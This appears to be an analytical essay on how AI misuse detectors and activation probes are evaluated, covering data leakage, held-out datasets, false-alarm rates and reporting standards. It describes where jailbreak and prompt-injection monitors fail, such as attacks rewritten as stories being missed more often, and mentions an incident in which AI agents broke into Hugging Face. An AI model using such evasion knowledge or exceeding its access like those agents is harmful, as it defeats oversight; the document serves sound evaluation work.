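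Those figures depend on weak labels. Jeon and colleagues based each reply's label on the benchmark's label for its prompt and did not check the reply itself, so a refusal would get the same label as a harmful answer to the same prompt. The published precision, sensitivity and share of flagged replies also imply that only 4–5% of the replies were labelled harmful, which is surprisingly low for labels based on safety benchmark prompts. Jeon and colleagues do not explain why.

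### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides the clearest comparison for language-model data. Fomin trained probes to detect jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material a model reads, such as an email. Fomin combined 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two used the same system prompt and the same kind of attack, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 sources.

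The main probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin first tested it with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, in which prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test sets. Fomin then trained 17 probes, each on all datasets but one, and tested each probe on the dataset left out of its training.

| Monitored model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets held out | Published gap, in points |
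|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, so one of the published figures must be slightly wrong. The AUCs in the last test are probably a little too high, because Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets.

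The average covers large differences between datasets. With Llama, accuracy on a held-out dataset ranged from 42.8% for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6% for Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. Results also depended on the monitored model. On InjecAgent, where the attacks appear in the output of an agent's tools, the probe detected 98.9% of attacks with Llama and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

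Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the Llama AUC. The interval is narrow because it treats the 105,000 prompts as independent. For a claim about new sources, the relevant sample size is the 17 datasets. If these datasets were a random sample of possible sources, the average accuracy of 80.6% would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

### Sensitivity and false alarms on a new source

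Some of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious or only harmless examples, so accuracy on them is the sensitivity or one minus the false positive rate, respectively. Two of these datasets also have an official test set, so results can be compared with and without data from the same source in training.

| Llama probe | Source in training | Source held out |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails wrongly flagged | 0.8% | 17.4% |
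| Mosscap attacks detected | 99.5% | 79.4% |

Mosscap contains attempts to make a model reveal a password. If one email in 1,000 contained such an attack, the rates in the first column would give a precision of 11%, and the rates in the second would give 0.5%. Most of the drop comes from the false positive rate, which is about 22 times as high in the second column. The calculation is only illustrative, because the two columns use different samples from each dataset and the second combines results from two probes.

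The increase for Enron probably arises because, without Enron, most of the emails left in training are attacks. Two of the other datasets contain emails with injected instructions, and nearly all of their examples are malicious, so the probe may learn that emails are suspicious. A company that wanted to scan emails would surely include harmless ones in training, so 17.4% is too pessimistic for that company.

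False positive rates on the other four harmless datasets ranged from 0.4% to 7.6% when Fomin held them out. An operator therefore cannot expect a benchmark's average rate to apply to a particular service.

The high share of malicious prompts also makes the benchmark a poor guide to precision. At a stricter threshold, the Llama probe detected 59.5% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. Those rates would give a precision of 93% if 47% of prompts were jailbreaks, but only 1.6% if one in 1,000 were.

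### Leakage or a harder task?

The gap can't all be attributed to leakage. Removing a dataset from the training data stops the probe from using near-copies and templates from that dataset, or recognising the dataset by its format, but it also takes away ordinary examples of that kind of attack. The difficulty of the prompts cannot explain the gap, because Fomin's two tests use the same prompts.

How much of this gap should count as leakage depends on which attacks the operator expects. If they are completely new kinds of attack, the detector will have none of these advantages in use, so the whole gap is overstated performance. But an operator who expects variations on known attacks can legitimately train on examples of them, so holding out a whole dataset makes the test harder than the detector's actual task.

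The probe could recognise the datasets. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. On the raw activations behind the AUCs above, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 14% for always naming the largest dataset.

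This shows that the probe could use the dataset's identity, but not that it depends on it. In a version of the probe that used sparse-autoencoder features, Fomin identified 14 influential features whose weights depended heavily on one dataset. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

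Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, with changes ranging from a gain of 21.4 points on one set of email attacks to a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing random directions made almost no difference. If the 16 directions had carried only information about the source, accuracy should have risen or stayed the same, so some of what identifies a dataset seems to help in recognising attacks too. This makes it hard to remove information about the source without also losing information about attacks. None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried raised overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

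Single-label datasets could explain the gap between accuracy in cross-validation and on held-out datasets, since gaps in the EEG studies were larger when labels were fixed. Fomin therefore calculated the gap for datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, and it was 41.1 points. Much of this came from BIPIA, a set of injection attacks in which 95% of prompts are malicious. Without BIPIA, the gap on the other five datasets was 12.5 points.

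This result shows that single-label datasets are not the only cause of the gap, but it does not measure how much of the 12.5 points is leakage. One of the five datasets, WildJailbreak, is still 91% malicious, although it is small and has little weight in the average. In the others, the probe can learn which attacks the dataset contains and what its labellers counted as malicious. Learning the labellers' criteria is an unfair advantage if the operator's criteria differ, but learning the attacks may not be.

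Fomin also tested the probe with whole categories held out. Removing both datasets of direct harmful requests from training, instead of one at a time, lowered accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had evidently helped the probe with the other. For jailbreaks and hidden injections, removing the related datasets as well lowered accuracy by only about one point. Related datasets helped little there, so what the probe lost when Fomin held out a single dataset was probably more specific to that dataset.

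A developer could separate these effects better by adding a third split to Fomin's two:

| Split | What is new in the test |
|---|---|
| Prompts at random | Only the individual prompt |
| Whole groups of near-duplicates and templates, with every dataset in training | The wording and the template |
| Whole datasets | The source as well |

The drop in score from the random split to the grouped one would measure how much copies and templates raise the score. The further drop to the last split would measure the effect of a new source, which still combines the effects of a new format, new label rules and new kinds of attack. Training sets should be about the same size in all three splits, so that a shortage of data doesn't add to the drops.

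Holding out a whole dataset can still leave some leakage. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. When one of these datasets is held out for testing, copies of its prompts remain in training, which may make the measured false positive rate too low. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap. The duplicates would also cause the algorithm above to join several harmless datasets into one group, so it would be better to delete the copies before looking for groups.

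A monitored model such as Llama or Qwen may have trained on public attack datasets, and it may then process those prompts differently from attacks written later. No split of the probe's data can remove this effect. To check for it, a developer needs some test prompts written after the model's training cutoff.

### Test data of a different kind

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept prompts separate and also tested their Gemini probes on different kinds of data from those used in training. Their harmless training prompts came from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another. None of the validation prompts involved coding, while all of the test prompts did. Some kinds of data appeared only in the test set.

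The table shows results on all nine test sets for the probe the team selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction.

| Test set | In training | In validation | Probe's error rate | Flash's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless, wrongly flagged** | | | | |
| Short prompts unrelated to cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | Yes | No | 6.71% | 14.09% |
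| Conversations about cybersecurity | Yes | No | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Very long coding prompts | No | No | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks, missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | No | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | No | No | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | No | No | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | 42.46% | 20.65% |

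The probe did better on one kind of attack that was absent from its training data than on another that was included. It missed 2.41% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, which it had never trained on, and 26.25% of attacks that ran over several turns, of which the training data contained only 41.

The prompted model, Flash, is a useful reference because it was not trained on any of these sets, so the split does not affect it. Its miss rate was 12 percentage points higher on attacks rewritten as stories than on the short attacks, so the stories are harder to detect regardless of the split. The probe's miss rate was 34 points higher. The additional 22 points may come from the lack of stories in the probe's training data, or the probe may be worse at processing stories. Flash may also have an advantage because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family, wrote the stories.

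Kramár and colleagues did not report results on test data of the same kind as the training data. Their results therefore show how well the probe performs under several changes from the training data, but not how much an easier split would have inflated its score.

Comparing whole prompts is not enough to find overlap, as the long attacks show. The team created 2,147 of them by combining harmful requests with large amounts of computer code. In 1,711 of these prompts (80%), the harmful request matched one in the short training data. A check for identical prompts would have found none of these matches, because the code made each long prompt different. The team removed the 1,711 prompts, leaving 436.

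It is unclear how many of those were in the final test. The paper's table of sample sizes still lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but almost all the published error rates for long attacks equal a whole number divided by 231, which suggests a much smaller test. If the test had 231 long attacks, the probe missed seven of them, and the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 1.5% to 6.1%. The real uncertainty may be greater, because the team placed requests at the beginning, middle or end of the code, and several test prompts may contain the same request.

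The 0.7% false positive rate is more relevant to precision in deployment than most published figures because the harmless test prompts include real user traffic. Combined with the result for short attacks, it would give a precision of about 12% if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack. This estimate covers only one product's coding prompts, and the true share of attacks is not public.

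## What an evaluation report should state and check

An evaluation report should let readers estimate how well a detector will work on new users and how many of its flags will be false. To do this, it should state how the developer split the data, how many independent harmful cases the test contained, and how common harm is in the traffic. Many of the figures AI companies publish about their detectors measure neither sensitivity nor precision.

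### What AI companies publish now

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger combination of a probe and a text classifier. In one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the previous version.

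This figure is a false positive rate from real use, not a sensitivity or a precision. If the system caught 90% of harmful queries (an invented figure), its precision would be:

| Harmful queries in traffic | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% |

Anthropic's post gives no prevalence, threshold, data split or error range, and it refers readers to a technical paper for details.

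The post also reports that people trying to break the system found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. Even if the attempts were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be 0.024 per thousand, almost five times as high. They probably weren't independent, since they took about 1,700 hours, or roughly two a minute, and many were presumably variations on the same idea. Readers would learn more from the number of attackers or distinct attack strategies than from the number of attempts.

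The published detection rate for another Anthropic system is measured against a second detector. Claude assesses each conversation for harmful activity right after it replies, and the company uses the results for monitoring, not blocking. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, this self-assessment finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

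The 78% would be the self-assessment's sensitivity only if the expensive classifier were always right. Suppose the expensive classifier flags 80 of every 100 harmful conversations. The self-assessment would catch about 62 of those 80 and anywhere from none to all of the other 20, so its sensitivity could lie between 62% and 82%. If the two tend to miss the same conversations, it would be near the bottom of that range. The expensive classifier's false alarms would add more uncertainty.

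The report should also state whether the 1% false-positive rate is per conversation or per assessment. If it is per assessment and the errors are independent, a harmless conversation with 20 assessed replies has an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

A flag rate is easier to observe but harder to interpret, because it combines correct and false flags. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi estimates that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, react to roughly 5% of ordinary queries. Most of those flags must be false if harmful queries are much rarer than 5%.

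Other claims compare a new system with an old one or test it on a known case. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests taken from real traffic and from people hired to attack the model. This helps compare the two models, but nobody can convert it into error rates for ordinary traffic. OpenAI also believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That test covers only one harmful unit, and by the exact bound for small samples, one success out of one is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%, even before allowing for the testers' knowledge of what had happened.

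OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training and how one of them related to the training data. It added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. These evaluations test the model's own behaviour, but readers of a detector's test also need to know how the training and test data are related.

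### What existing guidance asks for

Researchers in other fields have worked out much of what a report should contain. Baygin and colleagues want biomedical studies to state the independent unit, the data used for each preprocessing step, the method for selecting a model, the number of cases in each class, the treatment of missing data and the rule for combining results. They say that reporting only the use of ten-fold cross-validation is not enough. They refer to TRIPOD, a guideline for prediction models in medicine, for complete reporting.

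Platte and colleagues treat model testing as a measurement, which needs a stated reference level and uncertainty. They label the random-split score as an upper bound and report it next to scores from stricter tests on new phones, new people and later dates. They also train each setting many times and base the decision to deploy on the 5% quantile, the score that only the worst 5% of training runs fall below. One setting had a good average, but its 5% quantile was less than a tenth of what guessing would achieve. A developer who trains a detector once could get one of those bad runs, so a report should at least state how much results vary between runs.

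Anthropic has given similar advice about AI safety evaluations in general. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company recommends that developers check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, document the test configuration and test longer conversations. Under the first recommendation, evaluators who report an agreement rate between two automated detectors should also have people read a sample of the conversations.

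Some duties are already in force as company policies, which the companies wrote themselves and can change. Anthropic wrote its 2025 report on safeguards against weapons misuse because its Responsible Scaling Policy required such an assessment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI evaluates its models and safeguards at each stage of development and requires a safety review before a model can move to the next.

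### A minimum list

The list below is a proposal, not a summary of legal duties. The items on units, class counts and combining results follow Baygin and colleagues, and the recommendation to report error ranges agrees with Anthropic's advice. The items on overlap, threshold source and precision at a stated prevalence address the problems that are most serious when harm is rare.

The last column describes an invented detector that shows a helpline banner to people like the hospital worker. The developer tests it on 50 accounts that sent harmful messages, including hers, and on a random sample of 2,000 harmless accounts with 100 messages each.

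| What to state | Why readers need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | It determines which split is right | Showing a banner to users who are new to the detector |
| Window and unit | Rates by window and by unit can differ widely | Window: one message. Unit: one account |
| Split rule | It limits what the detector could have learned about the test cases | Random by account, with all of an account's conversations kept together |
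| Overlap found | A sensible rule can still leave copies on both sides | No shared accounts; six near-duplicates removed from training |
| Harmful windows and harmful units | The number of units limits what the test can show | 200 messages from 50 accounts |
| Results by window | They apply to actions on single messages | Sensitivity 70%, false positive rate 0.5% |
| Results by unit | They apply to actions on whole accounts | Sensitivity 88%, false positive rate 9.6% |
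| Precision at a stated prevalence | Test sets usually contain more harm than real traffic | 6.5% if 0.05% of messages are harmful; 1.4% if 0.15% of accounts are |
| Threshold source | A threshold chosen on the test data makes results too good | Set on separate validation accounts, for a false positive rate of 0.5% by message |
| Intervals by unit | Messages from one person are not independent | By message: sensitivity 60–80%, false positive rate 0.3–0.7%. By account: 76–94% and 8.4–11.0% |

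The hospital worker accounts for four of the 200 harmful messages but only one of the 50 accounts. The interval for sensitivity by message assumes an intra-unit correlation of 0.5, so the 200 messages provide about as much information as 80 independent ones.

Counting by account instead of by message raises the detector's sensitivity from 70% to 88%, but it also raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 9.6%. The 1,000 false flags fall on 192 of the 2,000 harmless accounts, and about 820 of them fall on the 20 accounts of the novelists and nurses. An operator who opened every flagged account would read about 74 accounts for each harmful one. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a banner, but not if it sends the account to a team of reviewers.

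The interval for the false positive rate by message is wide because of the same 20 accounts. Treating the 200,000 harmless messages as independent would give an interval about a sixth as wide. Precision by message could be anywhere from about 4% to 11% given the low and high ends of both message-level intervals, even if the prevalence is exactly right.

Prevalence by account has to cover the same length of time as the test. Over a longer period, more accounts send at least one harmful message, and more harmless accounts receive at least one false flag. A weekly prevalence therefore should not be combined with a false positive rate that covers a year of messages per account.

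Large message counts can make a test look stronger than it is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people, an average of about 2,660 each. A detector's false positive rate measured on this traffic would look almost exact because there are so many exchanges, but it would still depend on 50,000 contractors whose work may not resemble that of ordinary users.

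### Keeping a record of the split

Software may not follow the written rule it is meant to implement. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) reports such an error in his own research on how long lines of code survive. His programs kept counting lines as at risk of deletion after someone had rewritten them, contrary to the definition in his paper. The error affected a fifth of the sample and made several features look more protective than they were. He found it only by comparing the database query with the written definition.

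For a detector, someone other than the developer can do the same with the code that assigns accounts to the training and test sets. This requires the developer to keep a record of the assignment itself. Platte and colleagues could not say which phone and which person they had held out in their second mine, because their training logs did not record it.

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a package for the programming language R that stores the split with its random seed and a hash of its contents. A developer can publish the hash without revealing any accounts. An auditor who later receives the split file can use the hash to check whether it is the one the developer used.

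### Counting shared units and copies

The cheapest checks need no training at all:

1. For every kind of unit on record, such as account, conversation, source prompt and template, count the test windows whose unit also appears in training.
2. Repeat the count for harmful test windows alone.
3. Search for identical texts and near-duplicates across the split, and read the closest pairs.
4. Calculate the results again without the test cases that overlap with training, and report both versions.

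*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports counts of this kind. The team disabled parts of language models to see whether their output would resemble aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury. To judge the output, they trained a classifier on 2,584 transcripts of people with and without aphasia and 259 samples of garbled model text. They trained 20 versions, each with its own random split of the texts.

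On average, 89.2% of the human transcripts in a test set came from a speaker who was also in that version's training data. Between 146 and 170 of the 569 test texts also had an identical copy in training. About 157 would be expected per split, because 561 texts appeared twice in the data and the other copy of a duplicated test text had a 70% chance of going into training.

The team then scored only the held-out texts that occurred once in the data. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, partly because most of the excluded duplicates were transcripts of healthy speakers, which are easier to classify. But sensitivity, which does not depend on the mix of cases, also fell for every type of human speech. It fell most for Wernicke's aphasia, the rarest type, from 45.7% to 38.0%.

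Removing the copies did not remove the shared speakers. The team did not split the data by speaker, so nobody knows how much lower than 83.3% the accuracy would be for new speakers. Readers can see this limitation only because the team published the counts.

Evaluators still need to search for copies when they keep each source whole on one side of the split. Korkmaz combined gene measurements from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples in 14 studies and held out one study at a time. There were 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples that crossed the split, perhaps because the same patients appeared in more than one study.

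Korkmaz argues that these pairs do not inflate the score because repeated samples from one study stay on the same side of the split. But the pairs in this count all come from different studies, so that argument does not cover them. Some of them may not be copies, however. The counted pairs make up about 1% of all possible pairs, and Korkmaz notes that the count depends on the similarity threshold. Reading some of the pairs or checking patient records would be a better way to tell whether they are copies than adjusting the threshold.

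### Testing whether the detector recognises people

To find out whether a detector's input features identify people, a developer can try to predict the account from them, as Fomin did for whole datasets. With thousands of accounts, comparing pairs of messages is easier. The developer draws pairs of harmless messages from different conversations, with half the pairs from the same account and half from different accounts, and checks how often a same-account pair has more similar features than a different-account pair. A result near 50% suggests that this measure of similarity detects no personal traits.

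The messages need to be harmless because two suicidal messages may resemble each other for a legitimate reason. As with Fomin's datasets, a result well above 50% shows only that recognition is possible.

Shuffling labels within accounts is a closer test of what the detector uses. If four of the hospital worker's 40 messages are harmful, the developer reassigns those four harmful labels to randomly chosen messages from her account. The developer does this for every account in the training and test sets, then retrains and tests the detector. The shuffled labels still show which accounts contain harmful messages, but no longer show which messages are harmful.

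A detector can score well on such data without telling harmful messages from harmless ones within a conversation or account. In the three conversations from the earlier example, a detector that scored each message only by the share of harmful messages in its conversation would have an AUC of 0.69. The AUC would be far higher with realistic data. Suppose that 0.15% of accounts send harmful messages, that a tenth of those accounts' messages are harmful, and that all accounts send the same number of messages. A detector that identified those accounts perfectly, but could not tell one message from another within them, would have an AUC of 0.999.

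A detector can score high on shuffled labels without leakage. It might learn that harmful messages tend to occur in conversations about loneliness, which would help with new users too. The developer should therefore run the shuffle under both a window split and a unit split. If the score is much higher under the window split, the detector is using information about particular people that it would not have for new users.

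She can also compare messages only with others from the same account. In conversation A, she would pair each of the four harmful messages with each of the 36 harmless ones and report the share of the 144 pairs in which the harmful message scores higher. A detector that gives all the hospital worker's messages the same high score gets 50%. This measure needs no retraining, but leakage can still inflate it. When Gurov compared lines of code only with others from the same project, a leaky split raised the score from 0.61 to 0.71.

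### What a permutation test can miss

A permutation test checks whether a detector's score is better than chance. In the fast version that Korkmaz simulated, the program shuffles the labels 200 times while keeping the detector's predictions fixed. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the test flags the result.

Korkmaz simulated 9,000 datasets, some clean and some with one of four leaks. In the simulations below, the ordinary features contained no information about the outcome, so any success had to come from a leak or from chance.

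| Simulated leak | Alarms, 100 cases | Alarms, 250 to 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6–9% |
| Average outcome of each person, used as a feature | 85% | 100% |
| Average outcome of each batch, used as a feature | 89% | 100% |
| Noisy copy of the outcome, used as a feature | 100% | 100% |
| Later value of a measurement | 9% | 6–9% |

The first two leaks have close equivalents in chat data. For example, a developer might add an account risk score as a feature and calculate it from labels that include the test message's own label. A unit split would not prevent this mistake, because the simulations leaked even though they all kept each person on one side of the split.

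The test did not detect the leak of later values because, in these simulations, the later measurement was unrelated to the outcome when no real signal existed. We therefore cannot infer from this result how well the test would find such a leak in real data.

When Korkmaz kept whole batches together in another set of simulations, the test raised an alarm in only one of 50 runs with the batch leak, compared with 49 of 50 under a split by person. If a test fold contains a single batch, the leaked average is the same for every case in it and cannot improve the ranking, so the leak may have caused little inflation for the test to detect. But a batch average can still shift all scores in a fold up or down, so a developer who uses one threshold for all folds could get misleading sensitivity and precision even though the ranking test found nothing.

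More seriously, when the features did contain real information, the test raised an alarm on 84% of the clean datasets, including all of those with 1,000 cases. It cannot distinguish a leak from a detector that works. Korkmaz acknowledges this and combines the test with searches for duplicates and suspicious features, but those searches can miss leaks. At its strict setting, the check of single features found the noisy copy of the outcome every time but none of the other leaks.

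### Rerunning the test with coarser splits

The most informative check is to test the same type of model under several splits that each keep larger units together. Gurov did this for a model that predicts which lines of code programmers will remove. The window here is a line, which belongs to a file, a directory and a commit (a set of changes that a programmer saves together).

Gurov became suspicious when an early model, tested with a split by file, reached an AUC of 0.92, because nothing else in his data suggested that the fate of a line was so predictable. He then changed the split but kept the same type of model and the same lines. The scores below are concordances, the share of pairs of lines that the model ranks in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5.

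| How Gurov divided the lines | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By removal event, so that lines removed together stay together | 0.77 |
| By commit or by directory | about 0.75 |
| By date, training on the past | 0.72 |

Every feature was known when the programmer wrote the line, so the model had no direct information about the future. The split by file still leaked information because one commit often adds lines to several files, and these lines share a context and tend to be removed together. Keeping files whole left lines from the same commit on both sides of the split. Gurov first attributed the leak to shared removals, but he corrected this explanation because grouping lines that were removed together lowered the score less than grouping lines by the commit that added them.

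The equivalent in chat data is a jailbreak that many accounts use in the same week. A split by account can leave examples of it in both the training and test sets. If the score falls sharply when the developer splits by template or by week, she has found a grouping that she had overlooked.

The fall in score from the split by file to the split by date also depended on the outcome. It was only about 0.06 for small local edits, which depend more on the line and its surroundings, and 0.11 for removals. A developer who looks for both cyber misuse and suicidal intent should therefore run the comparison separately for each, since a small fall for one does not mean the fall will be small for the other.

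An evaluation that splits data by date should be repeated with several cut-off dates. Gurov's score for removals ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 over five cut-off dates, and the table gives the highest of these. The score for local edits stayed between 0.70 and 0.76. Someone who tested at only one date could have concluded that removals were fairly predictable or almost random, depending on the date.

The developer should decide which split matches the intended use before seeing the results, and treat the others as diagnostics. A lower score is not always more accurate. Splitting by whole project gave the lowest scores, but it measures how the model would do on projects it has never seen, which was not the use Gurov had in mind.

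Gurov also suggests reading the cases with the highest scores. In an early draft, programmers had changed 80% of the 40 lines that the model rated most likely to need local edits. When he read the lines, he found this result less impressive than it looked, because 37 of the 40 were obvious cases, such as forgotten debugging output. Similarly, a detector's top-scoring messages might all contain the word "suicide". A keyword search would then do as well, and the developer should report the search's results for comparison.

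### Objections

Privacy rules may prevent a developer from linking messages to accounts. She can still keep all of an account's messages together in either training or test if the logging system sorts accounts into buckets. When the system stores a message, it can use a secret key to convert the account number into one of, say, 200 bucket numbers, and store only the bucket number with the message. Every message from an account goes into the same bucket, along with messages from many other accounts. The developer then assigns whole buckets to training or test, and resamples buckets to calculate confidence intervals.

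This loses some information. If 50 harmful accounts fall into 200 buckets at random, they occupy about 44 of them, so the number of buckets containing harmful messages slightly understates the number of harmful people. The method also cannot link two accounts that belong to one person. Because few harmful accounts share a bucket, harmful messages with the same bucket number probably come from the same person, so the bucket numbers still need protection.

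A provider can also count the overlap internally and release only totals. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for research on how people use Claude, a pilot in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions written by outside researchers. Each research group's sample had about 250,000 conversations, and the groups received only aggregate findings, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Outside researchers could ask in the same way how many test accounts also appear in a detector's training data. Since providers delete old conversations, they would have to count the overlap when they create the split and save the result.

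If no kind of linking is possible, the developer can split by conversation and report the result as an upper bound, as Platte and colleagues do with their random split. The result is usually an upper bound, although leakage can occasionally lower a score.

A second objection is that disclosure helps attackers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document, and the company says it made the redactions partly because some information could enable attackers. This is a good reason to withhold details an attacker could use, such as the exact threshold, examples of messages the detector missed, or a table showing which kind of attack it misses most often.

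Most of the minimum list is far less sensitive. An attacker would probably not benefit from learning that the developer split the data by account, that the test set contained 50 harmful accounts, or that the interval for sensitivity runs from 76% to 94%. The developer can describe how she chose the threshold without publishing its value, and can give precision for several hypothetical prevalences if the real one is confidential. For the sensitive details, a company can give auditors the full report and publish an overall figure, or fix a weakness before describing it.

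Developers can fairly object that some of the checks take too much computation, but others take little. Counting shared accounts takes one database query. Rerunning a probe under another split is also quick, because the developer can store the activations once and retrain only the small classifier. A large fine-tuned model needs a full training run for each split. Shuffling takes the most computation, since a reliable version retrains the detector after each shuffle. Korkmaz's 9,000 simulations took about 75 minutes with fixed predictions, and he estimates that retraining for every shuffle would have taken more than 100 hours.

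A developer who can do only one extra training run should use it for the unit split that matches the intended use, unless she has already run that split. Finding and labelling more harmful accounts usually costs more than any of these checks. If she cannot afford it, she can still report how few harmful accounts the test had.
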